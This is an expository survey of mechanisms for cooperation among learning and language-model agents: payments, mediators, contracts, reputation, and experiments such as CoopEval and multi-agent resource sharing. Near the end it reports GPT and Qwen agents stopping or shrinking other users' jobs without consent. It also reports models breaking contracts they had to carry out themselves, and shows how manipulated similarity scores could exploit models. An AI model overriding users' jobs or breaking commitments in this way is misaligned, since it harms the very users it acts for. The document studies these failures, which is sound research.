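An outside payer leaves every move to the players. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, a paper first published in 2004, consider a payer that can promise rewards for particular outcomes but cannot forbid moves or charge the players anything. They ask how much it must actually pay to make a chosen outcome $z$ the result of dominant strategies. The answer is

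$$k(z) = \sum_i \Big(\max_{a}\, u_i(a, z_{-i}) - u_i(z)\Big),$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, $z_{-i}$ is everyone else's part in the outcome and $a$ is any move open to player $i$. Each term is the most that a player could gain by departing from $z$ alone. The sum is zero exactly when $z$ is a Nash equilibrium. The payer may also have to promise money for other outcomes, but these promises cost nothing if those outcomes never happen.

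In the medium-risk stag hunt, one player could get both to hunt by insuring the other against the loss from hunting alone. An outsider can insure both players. If it promises 8 to anyone who hunts alone, a lone hunter ends up with 2 instead of −6, so hunting is better than foraging whatever the partner does. The outsider never has to pay because both players hunt.

The same method is expensive in the prisoner's dilemma. A player facing a cooperator gains 1 by defecting, so the payer has to give each player at least 1 for mutual cooperation, or at least 2 per round in total, for as long as cooperation is to last. The players could get the same result for free by promising each other payments that cancel out, but an outsider that can only give money cannot recover any of it. Outside money is therefore cheap when it only insures players against a partner's failure to cooperate, but expensive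 when players would gain by defecting against a cooperator.

The formula assumes that the payer can observe the players' moves and that the players believe its promises. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) makes the same assumption about trust when applying the method to transport operators.

Private information can make the method fail however much the payer offers. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, a player should choose one action after one private signal and a second action after another signal, but the payer sees only the action. To get the right choice after the first signal, the payer must offer at least 7 more for the first action than for the second. After the second signal, it must offer at least 1 less for the first action than for the second, so no payments can produce the right choice in both cases.

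### Steering no-regret learners

Learners may take time to discover that an action has become dominant, and the payer has to compensate their partners for mistakes in the meantime. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, worked out how much this costs. They scale the game's payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. In each round, a player who plays its part in the target equilibrium receives two payments:

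- a small bonus $\alpha$
- a further 1 if any other player has not played its part

The second payment compensates a player for others' mistakes, like insurance for a lone hunter. It makes the target action at least as good as any other, and the bonus makes it better by at least $\alpha$. A learner whose regret over $T$ rounds is at most $R$ can therefore depart from the target in only about $R/\alpha$ rounds. The bonuses cost about $\alpha T$ per player, and the compensation costs about $R/\alpha$ for each partner. Setting $\alpha$ to about $\sqrt{R/T}$ balances the two costs.

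For standard algorithms, regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T}$, so the total payment grows like $T^{3/4}$ and the payment per round shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$. With 16 times as many rounds, the total would be 8 times as large and the payment per round half as large. The share of rounds in which players miss the target also shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no fixed total budget is enough to steer all no-regret learners. Their proof uses learners that return to a bad equilibrium whenever the payments no longer make it unstable, and that stay there permanently once they have exhausted the budget. Ordinary learners may be easier to steer. In most of the games the researchers tested, learners reached the exact target after a finite number of rounds, with no single payment above about 8 times the highest game payoff.

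A payer can steer players to a better outcome and let the payments shrink to nothing only if that outcome is already an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in the standard prisoner's dilemma, so the payer would have to keep giving each player about 1 per round to sustain it.

To reach equilibria in which players randomise, the payer must also recommend moves. It could then steer players in Garrido-Merchán's game of chicken to the best equilibrium that a shared signal allows, but not to full cooperation.

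The payer doesn't need to know which algorithm the learners use, but it must know the game's payoffs and a limit on the learners' regret. In one-move games it also needs to see everyone's moves. Games with several steps are harder:

- **The payer sees complete strategies.** It knows what each player would have done even in situations that did not arise. A fixed limit on individual payments is enough, and the average payment still shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$.
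- **The payer sees only the moves made.** No single limit on payments works for every game, because a cooperating player may so rarely reach the point where others let it down that only a very large payment there would matter. If the limit can grow with the number of rounds, steering works, but the average payment shrinks only like $T^{-1/8}$.

In another version, the payer works out the best equilibrium while it steers the players there. No one yet knows whether the payer can do this in games with several steps when it sees only the moves made.

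### Payments through a hierarchy and rewards set by a designer

Players don't need an outsider if those who benefit from an action can pay for it themselves. Scheid and colleagues study players arranged in a tree, where each player can pay those directly below to follow its recommendations. The payment must at least equal what the lower player gives up by following the recommendation. If the lower player earns 1 from idling and 0 from working, and the work is worth 3 to the player above, the player above gains 2 after paying 1.

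Players higher up must account for these payments in their own offers. Scheid and colleagues prove that if every player offers the smallest payments that work, their selfish choices produce the highest total reward. In their learning algorithm, which also works upwards, each player waits until those below respond reliably before estimating what to offer. The average loss of welfare then shrinks to zero.

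This result assumes that players can see the actions they pay for and do not try to manipulate each other, for instance by exaggerating their costs. It also assumes that each player's action directly affects only that player and the one above. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player affects the other, so players can also use promises to gain an advantage.

A designer who controls the agents' training can change their rewards without paying anyone. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) did this with a small harvesting game where two agents share a tree with 16 apples. They scored each run by how well the group withstood and recovered from disruptions. The score combined the apples eaten and remaining, how equally the agents ate, and how long they went without food. It penalised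 runs that did badly on any one of these measures.

The researchers then learned a reward function that gave higher total reward to higher-scoring runs, and trained PPO agents on it. Agents trained on a combination of this reward and their individual rewards depleted the apples less often and maintained their performance under disruption.

The method saves the designer from writing a suitable reward by hand, but someone still has to choose what counts as a good outcome and impose the reward on every agent. Ivanov and colleagues point out that a designer can program a self-driving car's reward but not the interests of the people who use it. If the new reward makes an agent serve its owner less well, the owner has a reason to restore the old one.

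### How much trust a third party needs

Trusted mediators and outside payers need less power than a trusted enforcer of cooperation, who would remove the dilemma altogether. In the stag hunt, the payer only has to convince players that it could and would pay 8 to a lone hunter. Learners that respond only to rewards they have received don't need to be convinced, but the payer has to make real payments while they learn.

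A mediator also needs delegation to be binding, although players enter into it voluntarily. Otherwise, in the prisoner's dilemma, a player could take back its move after the mediator had cooperated for both, and would then defect and earn 3. Ivanov and colleagues run the mediator centrally so that agents cannot pretend to delegate, and mention cryptography as a possible alternative. McAleer and colleagues suggest using platforms and network routers that already act for their users. These are already trusted parties, so using them as mediators would only change how they act.

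Voluntary delegation also gives agents some protection against a bad mediator, since they can stop using it. They have less protection against a payer with harmful aims, who can steer them to a bad equilibrium as cheaply as to a good one. In the stag hunt, suppose an outsider promises 2 to anyone who forages while the other player hunts. Foraging then earns 3 against a hunter, compared with 2 for hunting together, and it is also the better choice against a forager. Both players therefore forage and earn 1, so the outsider has halved their payoffs without paying anything. Both would be better off if neither could accept the money.

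## Language-model agents offered four mechanisms: the CoopEval study

The mechanisms in the earlier sections are hard to rank because each research group tested its own mechanism on its own agents and games. Researchers usually have to build a learning agent for one mechanism, but a language model can read the rules of any mechanism and play by them. In the CoopEval study, Tewolde and colleagues used this ability to offer the same agents four mechanisms in the same games: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts.

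### The models and the games

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own total points. They left the games unnamed and labelled the moves A0, A1 and so on, to discourage models from reciting textbook answers.

Two of the four dilemmas were the standard prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game in which the pool grows by half. The other two were:

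- **Traveller's dilemma:** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both earn that number. Otherwise both earn the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Both naming 5 is best for the pair, but a player who undercuts with 4 earns 6. The same reasoning then favours 3 over 4 and 2 over 3.
- **Trust game:** Player 1 decides whether to invest with player 2, who decides whether to share the returns. Each earns 10 if player 1 invests and player 2 shares. Player 2 earns 20 by keeping everything, which leaves player 1 with 0. If player 1 expects this, it does not invest, and both earn 4.

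Every combination of models played each game three times under each mechanism, except under reputation, where partners changed every round. In total the models made more than 50,000 decisions.

### How the mechanisms worked

Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds. For mediators and contracts, each model drafted a proposal, and the players chose one by approval voting. They then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or, in the contract games, whether to accept the winning contract, whose payments the game made automatically.

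Under the reputation mechanism, the game also had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, but players met new partners every round and saw a record of those partners' recent games. A defector therefore risked punishment from strangers rather than from the player it had exploited. In the simpler version, the record covered only the partners' own games, while the fuller version added the games of their earlier partners, and so on.

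The fuller record helps players tell punishment from exploitation. Suppose player A exploits an innocent partner, and player B later defects against A to punish it. Player C meets B next. If C sees only that B defected, it may punish B, which gives B a reason not to punish A. If C can also see what A had done, it knows that B's defection was justified.

### Cooperation and defection in equilibrium

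Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player strictly prefers an outcome to some equilibrium of a one-round game, then repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can each support that outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round.

The proof for reputation uses a rule in which every player starts in good standing and loses it permanently by defecting when all its current partners are in good standing. Players cooperate if all their partners are in good standing and defect otherwise. As with grim trigger, a defector in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 immediately and then loses 1 in each later round. With an 80% chance of continuing after each round, the game lasts four more rounds on average, so the expected loss is 4.

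In the experiments, models were given only three rounds of history, so punishment might last only three rounds. The expected loss is then at least 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³, or about 1.95, which still exceeds the gain. But for such short histories, and for the simpler version of reputation, Tewolde and colleagues prove only the weaker result that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. Unlike in Haupt and colleagues' negotiation with a single proposer, this includes contracts, because a player that expects the others to reject every contract loses nothing by rejecting them too. The theorem therefore shows that the agents could cooperate, but not whether they would.

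### Scores under each mechanism

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when all players defect and 1 is the payoff when all cooperate.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, simpler record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
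| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, the five newer models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o often cooperated, and the others exploited it.

The ranking depends on the mix of games. Contracts and mediators did about equally well in the prisoner's dilemma, and most of the contracts' lead came from the public goods game. In the trust game, repetition alone did better than either.

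Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt in which hunting together gave each player a payoff of 5, and the ranking of the mechanisms was nearly reversed. The two reputation versions averaged 4.96 and 4.89, contracts averaged 4.33, and models without any mechanism averaged 3.67. Joint hunting is an equilibrium of the original game, so players only need reassurance that the others will hunt, which a record of past hunting can provide. Contracts were the only mechanism under which GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B struggled, perhaps because the contracts complicated a fairly simple choice.

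Contracts and mediators worked largely because one good proposal was enough for the whole group. Of the contracts that models drafted, 94% in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the others did. Once a mediator was in place, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to it, which made mediation less effective. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the dominant choice but still picked at random to be unpredictable.

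Agents could also earn very different amounts even when the group average was high. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's average varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues observed more generally that Claude could be too generous in its contracts.

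The contract score also depends on automatic payment. Sajja and colleagues found that models often break contracts they have to carry out themselves.

### Why reputation did badly

Repetition and reputation offer the same gain and loss from defecting, so incentives alone cannot explain the gap between them. The models seem to have had trouble interpreting the records. Under reputation, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other mechanism.

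Models also undermined the reputation mechanism by cooperating less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record. A player that expects this gains little from building a good reputation. Models cooperated least with partners that had just defected, defecting against them 80% to 100% of the time.

Defection was also common from the start. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, the models other than Gemini defected or undercut 50% to 100% of the time. When partners change every round, a few early defectors can leave many players with defections on their records, including players who defect only to punish them.

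The fuller version scored lower, so more information made things worse. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, both versions did best or nearly best when models saw only two rounds of history. In the simpler version, payoffs also fell as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, although a longer future should strengthen the incentive to cooperate. Results under repetition changed little with either the length of the history or the chance of another round.

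Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can see what they change. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator the agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With a reputation record, the agent has to work out what past behaviour means and how to respond. Tewolde also notes that the models could vote on contracts and mediators but couldn't agree on a rule for judging records. Reputation might rank higher if they could, so the low scores are evidence against the two reputation designs tested more than against reputation in general.

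### Selection among fixed models

The first set of scores assumes that every model is equally common. Tewolde and colleagues then asked what would happen if users kept moving to the models that earned more. If $x_m$ is the share of model $m$ and $u_m$ its average payoff against the current population, each step changes its share to

$$x_m \leftarrow \frac{x_m\, e^{0.1 u_m}}{\sum_k x_k\, e^{0.1 u_k}}.$$

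This is the multiplicative-weights rule with models in place of actions. If one model keeps earning 0.5 more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's doubles about every fourteen steps. The simulation ran for 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

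Without a mechanism, selection removes GPT-4o, the only model that others could exploit, and payoffs fall. When a mechanism is available, selection removes the models that use it poorly, so the remaining models mostly meet partners that cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues did not run this simulation for reputation, because partners change under that mechanism and there is no fixed table of what each combination of models earns.

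The repeated public goods game had the most room for improvement. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round, while Claude and the two versions of Gemini earned more in the long run. When the models have equal shares of the population, only one game in eight draws all three players from the more cooperative half. As that half takes over, nearly every group consists of cooperators, and the score rises from 0.33 to 0.99.

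Selection can also reverse a ranking. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started as the second-best model but finished second-worst, because it had been profiting from partners that later disappeared.

No model changes its own behaviour in this process. The rise to nearly 1 shows that the cooperative models among these six outcompete the rest once a mechanism is in place. It is much weaker evidence about agents that update their own weights, which could find ways to exploit the mechanism that none of the six models tried. Piche and colleagues' models, for instance, became greedy when they trained on repeated games. Selection can also only spread behaviour that some model already shows, so a population in which every model defected would have kept defecting.

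### Reasoning models that free-ride

Earlier work had suggested that reasoning makes models less cooperative. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and contributions grew by a factor of 1.6.

Before contributing, each agent joined one of two groups. Each group had its own pool, and members of one group could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, while each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from its target.

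Punishment could have solved the dilemma. If all seven agents join the group that allows it, an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets about 4.6 back, a net loss of about 15.4. A free-rider would lose 18 if each of the other six spent one token punishing it, so it would lose less by contributing. But punishing is itself a social dilemma, because the punisher gives up tokens while the whole group benefits.

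| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | How often it gave 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last four are reasoning models. Free-riding was common in three of them, but o3-mini with medium reasoning never free-rode and mostly contributed a fixed amount, around half its tokens. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning each come from a single run.

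The cooperative models matched or approached the average contribution of 18.3 in an earlier experiment with people, but they enforced cooperation differently. People punished more often than they rewarded, whereas the models without reasoning strongly preferred rewards. Groups of identical agents that already cooperated hardly needed the threat of punishment, so the experiment does not show how these models would respond to a determined free-rider.

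Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the agents no goal, whereas Tewolde and colleagues told them to maximise their own points. GPT-4o never free-rode in the first study but free-rode about 80% of the time in CoopEval's one-round public goods game. The games also differed in length and in whether agents could punish, so the instruction may not be the only cause. Still, the difference in results is a reason not to treat a model's level of cooperation as fixed. In CoopEval, Qwen3-30B and the version of Gemini without reasoning defected as consistently as the reasoning models. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers train all recent models on text produced by reasoning models.

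### Newer models and similarity

Newer models have since replaced all six in CoopEval. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, repeated the one-round prisoner's dilemma without a mechanism on nine models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. All except GPT-4o again defected essentially every time. They did not rerun the four mechanisms, so their ranking still rests on results from the older models.

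They tested a fifth mechanism instead, which tells each player how similar the other's decisions are to its own. Suppose a player believes that, with probability $b$, the other will make the same choice it does, and will otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns $2b$ on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if $b$ is above 1/2. The argument is controversial because choosing to cooperate only gives evidence about what a similar player will do, without causing that player to cooperate. A player that considers only the effects of its own choice still defects, even against an exact copy.

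Six of the nine models reasoned roughly in the first way. They always defected when told that the similarity was 0% and always cooperated from some point between 60% and 80% upward. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of cases at a similarity of 80%, its highest rate, but never at 100%.

This mechanism requires no payments or enforcement, but it needs an honest and relevant measure of similarity. Gemini and Claude also cooperated when told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Models that judged each other's answers tended to rate themselves as very similar, even where their answers on a hard knowledge test often differed. Anyone who supplies the score could therefore persuade such a model to cooperate and then exploit it.

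When Kundu and colleagues used similarity scores based on models' real answers, average payoffs ranged from 0.02 to 0.80 on the CoopEval scale, depending on the test and on who judged the similarity. The highest payoff is slightly below what contracts (0.84) and mediators (0.83) scored in the prisoner's dilemma. Kundu and colleagues place the best versions level with contracts, but they compare a prisoner's dilemma result with CoopEval's average over four games.

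Similarity can also do harm where agents need to make different choices. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made most of the agents crowd onto the same road, because they all reasoned alike about what the others would do. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. An agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, so the outcome was not an equilibrium.

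Groups of similar agents can do better when each agent receives different information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between two options, and the group completed more work if some of them picked the less popular one. With one model, giving each agent a different number raised the average number of completed tasks from 6.00 to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Agents using another model picked the same option every time, with or without numbers.

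### One agent for each user

Points in a matrix poorly represent the tasks people delegate. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 77 scenarios in which several users compete for a limited resource. They compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent.

In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible total. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent scored 64%, a team that could exchange messages scored 30%, and a team that could not scored 7%. Teams also did worse than a single agent in environments where developers shared a queue for merging code, where patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and where groups shared a food order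 or booking.

Inaction and interference were problems as well as open selfishness. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that took any action fell from 82% to 25%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent several times per run on average, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a group may score well by harming particular users.

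Messages were of limited help. In the shared orders and bookings, a user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not read it before committing. In the clinic, Claude Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70% of cases when they could send direct messages and in 81% when they could not, though they still had shared patient notes to work from.

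The remedies that worked left every user's goals and rewards unchanged:

- **Computing budget:** An extra agent that set priorities improved every Claude team, even when it could only give advice.
- **Code queue:** Claude Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader once they knew the release manager's priorities.
- **Clinic:** Firmer instructions about booking raised Claude Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the 84% of a single agent without those instructions.
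- **Orders and bookings:** A check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of failed Claude Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again.

These failures look more like poor coordination than like the prisoner's dilemma. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* removes the conflict altogether. The agents lost nothing by helping and were asked to help, yet across eight models the more capable ones were not reliably more cooperative. A contract that changes the payoffs would not fix an agent that never acts or does not read its messages. The fixes that Paliskara and colleagues tested need someone with authority over the shared system, and agents with different owners may have no such person.
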